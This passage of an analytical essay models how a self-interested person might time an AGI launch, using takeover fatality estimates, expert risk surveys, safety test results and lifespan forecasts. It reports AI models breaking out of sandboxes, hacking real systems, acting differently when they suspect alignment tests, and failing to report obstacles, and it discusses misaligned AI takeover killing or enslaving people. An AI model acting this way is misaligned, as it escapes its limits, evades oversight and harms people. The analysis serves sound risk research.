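The catastrophe risk and the death risk are the same in every row, but the person's choice depends on what life under lock-in would be like. If it would be pleasant, they should wait less than two years before launching, even though humanity has a 49% chance of losing its future. If it would be as bad as life with aligned AI would be good, they would rather AGI were never built than launched today. They start to prefer this when L falls below about −26. In the last row, launching today is worse than certain death, which is why the effective death risk exceeds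 100%.

The best delay changes by about five years between a lock-in as good as life with aligned AI and one that resembles life today. It changes by only another 1.4 years if the lock-in is no better than death. A person who hopes for centuries of better life would lose most of what they wanted if they merely kept their present life, so the value to them of a tolerable lock-in depends mainly on whether people living under it would share in the longer life.

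For someone who doesn't discount the future, a 40% chance of 1,400 good years is worth 560 years. If the lock-in meant 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, they would subtract 420. That leaves 140, which is still more than the 40 years they have now, but few people would take that gamble. Most would probably want several good years in return for one year of serious suffering, and they can use how many they would want to estimate L. A person who would demand ten years as good as life with aligned AI for each terrible one belongs in the last row, if the suffering lasted as long as the good life would.

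### Would a misaligned AI kill everyone?

How much of the catastrophe risk is a risk of death depends partly on what a misaligned AI would do with people after taking power. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that it would kill them. An AI with other goals could replace human workers with machines it doesn't have to pay, and could fuel its space probes with materials people depend on. People might also build a rival AI, so the first AI would have little reason to leave them alive.

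Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that this is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Bostrom writes that it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, citing this reply, another by Christiano from the following month, and Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the Basic AI Risk Case*.

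In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take effectively all power, about 50% of people now alive would die, on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that AIs with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to spare people could therefore be enough for the AIs to do so.

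He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85%. They might care a little about people themselves, or other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward them for sparing humanity. He thinks a slight motive wouldn't be enough in about a fifth of cases, because the AIs would be impatient, compete too fiercely with each other or fail to act on such a minor wish. He also allows a 30% chance that they care much more than slightly. Together, these estimates imply a 15% chance that industrial growth causes human extinction, and that it kills about 30% of people on average.

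People could also die in the takeover itself. Killing them might help the AIs win or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could be deadly too. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction, because the AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

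A reader who shared much of his reasoning put the chance that the AIs care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over, and that a failed attempt would more likely produce an AI that runs crude simulations of humans who praise its work all day. With those odds, and the same one-in-five chance that a slight motive isn't enough, industrial growth alone would cause mass death in about nine in ten takeovers.

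A slight motive may also not be enough to protect people. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy of around a hundred billion stars. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible wouldn't give up a galaxy for something it barely cared about, unless each extra star mattered less to it as it acquired more, or it cared about people for some reason it wouldn't trade away. Greenblatt's argument from the small share of resources needed is therefore much less secure than his estimate of that share, and the 85% is the number in his notes that deserves the most doubt.

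Greenblatt thinks people should usually act the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. For a self-interested person, how much the difference matters depends on how the survivors would live. If the chance of takeover is 60%, the person's risk of being killed is 15% or 54%. If survivors would live much as people do today, the best delay in the model above is 6.2 years at the lower risk and 8.1 years at the higher. If they would live as well as people with aligned AI, it is best to launch today at the lower risk and wait 7.4 years at the higher.

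Survival might not be comfortable. In Greenblatt's account, keeping the Earth intact would take more of the AIs' resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and keeping people only as digital copies of their brains could take even fewer. An AI with very little interest in people might choose the method that uses the least. Greenblatt also counts unwanted digital copying and drastic changes to people's minds as deaths if the people affected would consider them at least as bad as dying. Someone using his 50% in the four-outcome calculation would therefore need to move part of it from death to fates worse than death.

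Bostrom's own use of the dispute needs a similar correction. He writes that the highest tolerable chance of misalignment is plausibly "as high as 100%" on the assumptions of his simplest model, because some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. Suppose misalignment were certain and killed half of all people. The average person would gain only if survivors could expect more than 80 ordinary years of life, twice the 40 they have now. If survivors kept only their 40 years, launching would cut average life expectancy to 20.

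Deaths might also come years after AGI is launched. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a forum post, guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after a gradual transition to superintelligence that is somewhat nice to people but never fully aligned. If the end came after 30 years in which life was twice as good and ageing no longer killed anyone, those years would be worth about 39 undiscounted years of ordinary life at a 3% discount rate. That is more than double the 18.2 from never launching, so an impatient egoist could prefer this existential catastrophe to a world without AGI.

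### A lock-in that a selfish person might accept

The gap between selfish and longtermist choices is widest when an AI takeover would be pleasant for people now alive. Suppose the catastrophe risk is again 60%, but only 5 percentage points of that are a risk of death. The other 55 are the risk that a misaligned AI keeps everyone in comfort for 1,400 years and uses the rest of the universe for its own purposes. For a self-interested person with the preferences used in the table, the effective death risk is 5%, which is below their launch threshold of 25%, so they should want AGI today.

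A longtermist counts the whole 60% risk. With the figures used earlier for Binder's model, this means humanity should wait 39 years, until the risk is about 1%. For someone who is 31 now, the wait would mostly serve to prevent an outcome they would have enjoyed, and they would be 70 when it ended.

Binder noticed the same conflict over the risk of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, he writes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. He adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a selfish developer who would launch at any death risk below 72%, but who faces a risk of 80% with no further progress in sight, would never launch. If someone gave them a technique that cut the risk to 60%, they would launch, and everyone else would face a 60% risk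 instead of none.

Selfish people may still dislike being ruled, even if they live comfortably. If losing their freedom reduced the value of the long life by a tenth, the effective death risk in the example would rise from 5% to 10.5%, and they would still want AGI today. If it halved that value, the effective risk would be 32.5%, and they should wait about 2.6 years.

They would also depend on the AI continuing to treat them well. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that it stopped and killed them, their life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to 175. With the 3% discount rate, this lowers the value of the long life by only about a seventh. Someone who doesn't discount future years would lose seven-eighths of that value, and should care much more about who holds power after the launch.

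In a lock-in created by people, a person's prospects would depend on their place in it. The rulers and their friends could expect excellent lives, while their opponents might expect prison. Someone close to a leading AI project might reasonably see less personal danger in a quick launch than an outsider does, even if both estimate the same risk of catastrophe.

### Fates worse than death

One reader of Bostrom's paper thought it left out the most worrying possibility, that AI causes something much worse than everyone's death. The reader argued that many nearly successful attempts to align AI would typically end in inescapable servitude, especially if powerful people aligned the AI with themselves and ruled everyone else forever.

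Near-misses matter because an AI whose goals involve people in a distorted way might have a reason to keep them alive and suffering, while a completely indifferent AI would not. Greenblatt thinks training could leave an AI with odd preferences about humans, but he considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably replace those preferences with less specific ones. He also mentions that someone might harm people to threaten others who care about them, which would probably be worse for the victims than death.

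Safety work that only partly succeeds could therefore make a self-interested person worse off. In the row of the table where lock-in is as bad as life with aligned AI is good, lock-in counts as two deaths. If a year of research lowers the death risk from 30% to 25%, but three of those five percentage points shift to lock-in, the catastrophe risk falls from 60% to 58% while the effective death risk rises from 90% to 91%. The person would have no reason to welcome that year of research unless it led to further progress.

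The likelihood of servitude under human rulers depends more on psychology and politics than on computer science. Another reader pointed out that forced labour has no economic purpose once machines do everything better. Merely selfish rulers might be happy to help the poor when it cost them almost nothing. The critic answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, as kings did when they made their subjects call them "Your Majesty". When someone suggested in an earlier discussion that altruistic rulers would set up "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily, the critic asked why most people would end up there and not under a crueller ruler.

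A third participant asked those who expected kindness from the powerful to look at how people treat animals. The comparison is only partly fair, because farmers keep animals in bad conditions mainly to produce cheap food, and rulers with unlimited machines would have no such need. But it does show that people can ignore great suffering among those who can't resist. One optimist imagined an eternal utopia where everyone had been brainwashed into gratitude towards a "God-Emperor", and thought it imperfect but far better than a world of death and suffering. Greenblatt would count such brainwashing as death if it were drastic enough.

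The economic argument is a reason to doubt that there will be mass slavery, but not that a ruler will be cruel. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people create a lock-in, and that if they do, one subject in 20 has a ruler who treats them horribly. A randomly chosen person then has a 1.5% chance of being treated that way. If such a life is ten times as bad as life with aligned AI is good, that chance adds 16.5 percentage points to their effective death risk, even if all the other subjects live very well.

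Small chances of terrible outcomes can therefore justify longer delays than the same chances of death. When lock-in resembles life today, the best delay is 7.0 years. Moving one percentage point of probability from that lock-in to death lengthens the best delay by less than three weeks. Moving it instead to a fate ten times as bad as life with aligned AI is good lengthens the delay by 1.7 years. If the fate is a hundred times as bad, the best delay is about 17 years, and never launching becomes better than launching today.

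The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how bad a life could be made, or how likely such a life is. A large enough guess about either would justify almost any delay. But that uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, as models that include only death and success as outcomes do.

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, the forum post about the 55-year-old gambler, acknowledges that a risk of extreme suffering could reverse a selfish person's choice. It adds that some people may expect to recognise such a future early enough to end their lives, which would leave them facing only a risk of death. This is a poor safeguard, because the early signs might be ambiguous and a power that controlled everything could prevent people from dying.

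Bostrom limits his paper to "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would understand and not find outlandish. He leaves out "arcane" ones, such as simulations, aliens, trade between superintelligences and infinite ethics. He thinks these are important, but that they are harder to understand and would obscure simpler points. His list doesn't mention fates worse than death. One reader assumed he had excluded them as arcane, and another replied that they are "hardly arcane" because they occur every day. The second reader added that medicine able to cure every disease and stop ageing would also let people inflict far worse fates than are possible now.

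That reply is convincing. We can consider torture and slavery without any exotic theory, and anyone who treats a cure for ageing as mundane should treat very long imprisonment as mundane too. Leaving such fates out because they are improbable would require an estimate of their probability, which Bostrom doesn't give. His rule would also exclude some of the reasons to expect people to survive a misaligned AI, since Greenblatt relies partly on bargains with aliens and other superintelligences.

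If Finnveden and colleagues are right that AGI makes extreme lock-in feasible, delaying AGI would also delay the date from which a ruler could make their power permanent. But the extra time reduces the danger once AGI arrives only if people use it to limit what AGI's controllers can do, not just to make AGI obey them. A badly designed delay could even increase the danger. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong apparatus of control and push the world towards totalitarian rule.

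## What is known about the risk, the pace of safety work and the benefits

Most of the examples so far used illustrative figures for the risk of death, the speed of safety work and the length of life after AGI. There is evidence on all three, but little of it measures the quantities used in the timing formula.

### How likely AGI is to kill people

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the best-known survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals answered its questions. They gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% in two versions of the question and 10% in a third, which specified that the cause was people's failure to control the AI. Between 41% and 51% of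 respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance.

These answers can't be used directly as the risk of death, because they include futures in which people lose power but stay alive. They also forecast the risk at whatever time the danger arises, so they already allow for safety work done by then. The timing model starts with the risk of launching today. If AGI is ten years away and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a 5% risk on arrival implies a 14% risk if AGI were launched today.

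Estimates of the risk of extinction alone are lower. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, includes the most useful recent question because it is about deaths. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimate is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the estimate for 2100 is 2%. Such a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it, so if the chance of one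 is 10%, a randomly chosen person has between a 1% and a 10% chance of dying in it.

The same experts give a 15% chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause by 2100 if AI advances rapidly. That leaves roughly five percentage points for everything other than AI, or less than 0.1% a year, far below the 1% a year that one of Bostrom's readers suggested for nuclear war and similar disasters. The lower figure weakens the argument that young people should want AGI soon because the world is so dangerous without it.

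Small changes in a question can shift estimates by more than all these differences. In 2023 the institute found that people gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among audience members at Harvard, who were asked before the event almost the same question as the researchers Grace surveyed. People who attend an event about existential risk are presumably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers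 ranging from 5% to 95%.

Individual estimates vary even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both collect them. The table adds Geoffrey Irving's estimate and two from September 2026 by researchers at AI companies.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined |
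| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | AI kills everyone |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
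| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |

Christiano's estimate depends heavily on the definition. In *My views on "doom"*, the 2023 post that gave the 46%, he put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is again a statement about control, and he didn't say how many people would die.

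Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number, himself included, is making a wild guess. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that these percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her article also shows how easily they get distorted, because it quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and, a few lines later, turns it into a chance of destruction by 2030.

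### Near-certain doom and hardly any

Yudkowsky and Soares base their near-certainty of disaster on argument rather than polling. In their 2025 book they say that developers train AI systems but don't design the motives that result. Training rewards good behaviour in the situations it covers, but many different motives could produce that behaviour, and few of them would still favour keeping people alive once the system was powerful enough to get its way. They also argue that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, yet their methods have to work the first time on one that could, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

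A critic can treat this argument as a series of claims that must all be true. If there are three independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance of disaster is only 73%. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that disaster is the default and that survival requires several unlikely things to go right. Much of the dispute is about whether it is disaster or survival that depends on several things all happening. Their argument is a strong reason to reject a near-zero estimate of the risk, but an estimate of 95% also requires confidence that no partial success in alignment would be good enough, which is hard to know about systems nobody has built.

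At the other end, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun told his followers that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for calm by treating AI as a "normal technology". They argue that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, so people have time to find its faults, and that even a very capable system has no power unless somebody gives it some. The claim about slow adoption is plausible for hospitals and courts, but the claim about power looks weaker after a year in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems that nobody had given them access to.

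O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think most researchers hold something like the "normal" view. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise Grace's survey for treating AI researchers as if they could foresee the future. That criticism is fair, but the two surveys' results don't conflict, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

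Opinion may also have moved since then. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the size of any change is uncertain.

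For a self-interested person, a death risk of 3% and one of 50% are both defensible, and no survey can choose between them.

### How fast AI is getting safer

Some of the rates at which developers find their models misbehaving in tests have fallen fast, but nobody has measured the rate of safety progress that the timing formula uses.

In one of Anthropic's tests, models work in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment they are supposed to stay inside. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released later the same year, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, already had a rate of 3.3% before then.

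OpenAI's results are more mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company says the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had stopped them from doing the job properly.

Depending on the test, results in 2026 improved by 92%, stayed the same or got worse. It would be a mistake to put the 92% into the timing formula, which would then cut a 50% death risk to 4% in less than a year. The test covers a common and fairly minor fault in a system that can't kill everyone, while the death risk depends on what a much more capable system would do if it had a real chance to take power. Training that removes nearly all the common faults might also fix the fatal one or leave it untouched, and sandbox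 results can't show which.

Each new model is also more capable, so it can do more harm when it misbehaves, and people use it more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If the number of tasks grew 100-fold while the rate of misbehaviour fell from 39% to 3.1%, there would still be about eight times as many incidents.

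Alignment tests are becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see it misbehave in only 1.6% of cases. A later model that was just as dangerous but suspected a test 99% of the time would misbehave in 0.4% of cases and look four times as safe. There is no proof that Mythos 5.2 behaves well because it suspects a test, but a low rate of misbehavior is much weaker evidence of safety when that suspicion could also explain it.

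Suspicion of being tested can also cause harm outside tests, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test may act recklessly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

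By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A rising count doesn't prove that AI is becoming less safe, because companies have only recently begun to publish such cases and outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

Grace and colleagues surveyed experts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time found that the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. That constant figure is consistent with steady progress in safety work or with none. Safety work could have removed 10% of the risk each year, enough to halve it by 2023, without changing the estimate, because forecasters who already expected that work would have allowed for it in 2016. They would lower their estimate only if the work went better than they had expected.

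The comparison between slow and rapid AI progress in the 2026 forecasts is slightly more informative. Experts think a deadly AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly, and in their written comments both optimists and pessimists said faster progress leaves less time to adapt. This suggests they think extra time would help. However, the slow scenario may be safer mainly because its AI is weaker, so the ratio can't give a yearly rate. Anyone using the formula has to guess the rate, and neither 2% nor 50% a year would be unreasonable.

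### What AI could do for lifespans

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The forecast depends on the kind of AI he described, which doesn't exist yet, and he runs a company that sells AI.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a world of rapid AI progress in which life expectancy rises by 10 years and over a million fewer people die from diseases that medicine can't yet eradicate. Bostrom's average person would then have 50 years left instead of 40. Without discounting or any improvement in quality of life, the break-even risk of death is 20%, compared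 with 97% for a life of 1,400 years. Someone who trusts this forecast and puts the risk of death at 50% should prefer never launching AGI to launching it today.

However, the forecast may be too low for this purpose, because it concerns AI that matches or surpasses the best people, while most hopes of ending ageing depend on a superintelligence far beyond them.

AI has already helped to produce new medicines. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short, and a treatment for one lung disease is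 far short of one that stops ageing.

Longevity researchers also doubt radical life extension for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied death rates since 1990 in some of the world's longest-lived populations and found that gains in life expectancy had mostly slowed. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine could markedly slow ageing. This is good evidence that treating one disease after another won't produce very long lives. We can infer little from it about whether a superintelligence could slow ageing, because nobody in those 30 years had a treatment that did so.

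Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and small benefits are hard to tell from chance. A rough calculation supports this for treatments given to old people. Among 5,000 people with a yearly death rate of 2.5%, about 125 will die in a year. If a treatment halved that rate, about 62 would die in a treated group of the same size, and researchers could see the difference within the year. Healthy 25-year-olds rarely die, so the same trial would take far longer with them or would have to rely on signs of ageing in the blood or tissues. However well a treatment works, a one-year trial would miss harms that take ten years to appear.

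Patients could stay alive for 1,400 years if each treatment kept them alive until a better one arrived. They wouldn't need proof that a single treatment would work for that long, which nobody can provide in advance. On the evidence so far, ten extra years is a cautious estimate and 1,400 is a speculative one, with no good way to say how likely 1,400 is.

### When AGI might arrive

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, by the autumn of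 2028.

This is an extrapolation, and the tasks are mostly software work with answers that can be checked. A 50% chance of finishing a long programming job isn't the same as doing nearly all mental work well. But AI has repeatedly progressed faster than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

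In the spring survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40%. The survey's definition of AGI is also strict, so AI could become dangerous well before meeting it. A commercial system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel has to agree that it does.

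People inside the AI companies expect faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. It also reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, though it describes this estimate as probably too high. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. People at these companies know about unreleased systems, which is a reason to take the early dates seriously, but they also have a financial interest in AI being important. Even if AI research is automated, it may still take time to produce AGI.

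If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, most people now alive would live to see it. At 62 million deaths a year, about 130 million people, or 1.5% of the world's population, would die before then. By 2050 the total would be around 1.5 billion, and higher as populations age.

But an early arrival also leaves less time for safety work. If that work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, AGI that would have a 2% chance of killing someone if it arrived at the end of 2050 would have about a 20% chance if it arrived at the end of 2028. A person who now expects AGI two decades sooner than they used to has less reason to fear dying before it arrives, and should usually be more willing to accept a few years of deliberate delay.

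### Three sets of numbers

The next table shows the timing formula's results for three sets of inputs, using Bostrom's average person and a 3% discount rate. The death risk is the risk when AGI first becomes available, so each result is how much longer the person should want to wait after that date.

| | Optimistic | Middling | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death risk when AGI arrives | 3% | 20% | 95% |
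| Remaining risk removed each year | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected years left after a safe launch | 1,400, each twice as good | 100 | 50 |
| Break-even risk | 72% | 27% | 9% |
| Launch threshold | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Best extra delay | None | 7.2 years | About 130 years |

The optimistic case uses the AI experts' 2022 median estimate of extinction risk, and the pessimistic case uses a risk close to Yudkowsky's estimate. The middling case uses a compromise between the lowest estimates by worried researchers and Irving's 50%. Having 100 years of life left roughly matches Amodei's hope of living to 150, and having 50 left reflects the panel's 10-year gain. The rates of safety progress are guesses in all three cases.

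The optimist should want AGI as soon as it is ready, and the pessimist should want it never to arrive in their lifetime, though both would launch at almost the same level of risk. The pessimist expects much smaller benefits from AGI, which lowers this threshold, but also expects waiting to achieve little, which raises it. They disagree about delay mainly because the optimist puts the initial risk below the threshold and the pessimist puts it far above.

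Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their middling values, shows how much each matters.

| Input changed | Best delay with the optimistic value | Best delay with the pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Death risk | None | 22 years |
| Benefits | None | 18 years |
| Safety progress | 3.3 years | Less than two months |

The best length of delay depends most on the risk of death from AGI, and almost as much on the benefits. It also depends on how soon treatments reach people. If they arrived ten years after AGI's launch instead of immediately, the best delay in the middling case would rise from 7.2 years to about 11.

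Safety progress seems to matter least only because the middling person starts at a 20% risk. Someone who accepts Irving's 50% risk, with the same middling benefits, should want a delay of 4.6 years if safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, 16 years if it removes a tenth, and 45 years if it removes 2%. People who already think AI is very dangerous would therefore learn more about how long to wait from a good measurement of safety progress than from another survey of the risk. Safety progress is also the input with the least evidence.

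## What changes when people also care about others

Few people are purely self-interested. Most would give up something for their children, their parents or the survival of humanity, and being willing to make even a modest sacrifice can move the best launch date by years. One of Bostrom's readers calculated the shift by programming the basic timing model, in which a safe launch brings 1,400 more years of life and nobody discounts the future, and changing one assumption.

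### Giving up some of one's own life

The reader supposed that people would accept a 10% cut in their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations, then looked for the latest launch date that still gives them 90% of the highest life expectancy the model allows. With a death risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, a purely selfish person should launch after eight months and can expect 1,120 more years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait about 11 years.

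With this concession, no case in Bostrom's main table still favoured an immediate launch. Every date moved back by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every launch would be at least 28 years away. The reader noted that the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety work makes no progress.

The next table applies the same method to two starting risks, with progress of 10% a year.

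| Life expectancy given up | Launch date, 20% risk today | Risk at launch | Launch date, 50% risk today | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 1% | 3.4 years | 14.0% | 12.1 years | 14.0% |
| 10% | 10.9 years | 6.3% | 19.6 years | 6.3% |
| 50% | 38 years | 0.4% | 47 years | 0.3% |

People willing to give up a little of their own life expectancy for others can accept a long delay, because life expectancy barely changes near the launch date that maximizes it. At that date, the benefit of a slightly safer launch exactly offsets the extra chance of dying before it. If the risk today is 20%, the first extra year of delay reduces life expectancy by less than two years and lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points. The loss grows with further delay, and waiting from year 10 to year 11 reduces life expectancy by about 17 years while lowering the risk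 by only 0.7 points.

Giving up a tenth of one's life is therefore a bigger sacrifice than it sounds. Someone who keeps waiting when it means losing 17 years of life to cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points values humanity's survival at about 2,400 years of their own life, much more than the 1,400 years they hope to live. If they valued it as much as their own long life, they should launch after about seven years, at a risk of 9.5%. If they valued it a tenth as much, they should launch after about 17 months. The reader called the method crude. It fits people who set aside a fixed share of their lives for others, as some people give away a tenth of their income. People who weigh each extra year of delay against what it achieves would stop waiting sooner, though still later than an egoist.

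The burden of a delay would also fall very unevenly. When death rates rise with age, a selfish 25-year-old facing a 50% risk should want to wait 26 years, so a 19.6-year delay would be no sacrifice for them. An 80-year-old would very probably die before it ended.

### Parents, children and grandparents

People usually care most about their relatives. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who would gain from an early launch but wants a later one for their grandchildren's sake. He adds that young people might want AGI sooner for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out. Friendship doesn't clearly favour an earlier or later launch, because many of an old person's friends have died and a young child hasn't yet made many.

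Whether concern for the young and concern for the old cancel out depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose. Take an 80-year-old woman and her 25-year-old grandson, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. With a ten-year delay, he gains about 450 expected years and she loses about 190, compared with launching today. Suppose each values a year of the other's life half as much as a year of their own. She counts his gain as 225 years, which is more than her loss, so she now prefers the delay. He counts her loss as 95 years, so he still prefers the delay. If she had four such grandchildren, she would prefer it even if she valued their years only about a ninth as much as her own.

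If the risk starts at 5%, the result reverses. A ten-year delay adds only about 40 years to the grandson's life expectancy and takes more than 700 from his grandmother's. He should want AGI today even if he values her years only a tenth as much as his own.

Bostrom is right about the total, because if relatives care equally about each other, adding up everyone's concerns increases the weight of both sides in the same proportion and leaves the best compromise unchanged. But each person's own preference moves towards whatever suits the relative with more at stake, usually the younger one when the risk is high and the older one when it is low. A family or an electorate could therefore vote differently once its members take each other's interests into account.

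Bostrom also mentions an effect that slightly favours delay for prioritarians. If they give extra weight to old people's interests, they also give extra weight to old people's wishes, many of which concern younger relatives.

The forum post *Saying the quiet part out loud* openly defends gambling civilisation's future for the chance that its writer and the people around them will live longer. It notes that this preference causes less conflict than most selfishness, because people alive today will probably survive or die together. But people's interests match only as far as their life expectancies do, and those can differ widely, as they do for the grandmother and grandson.

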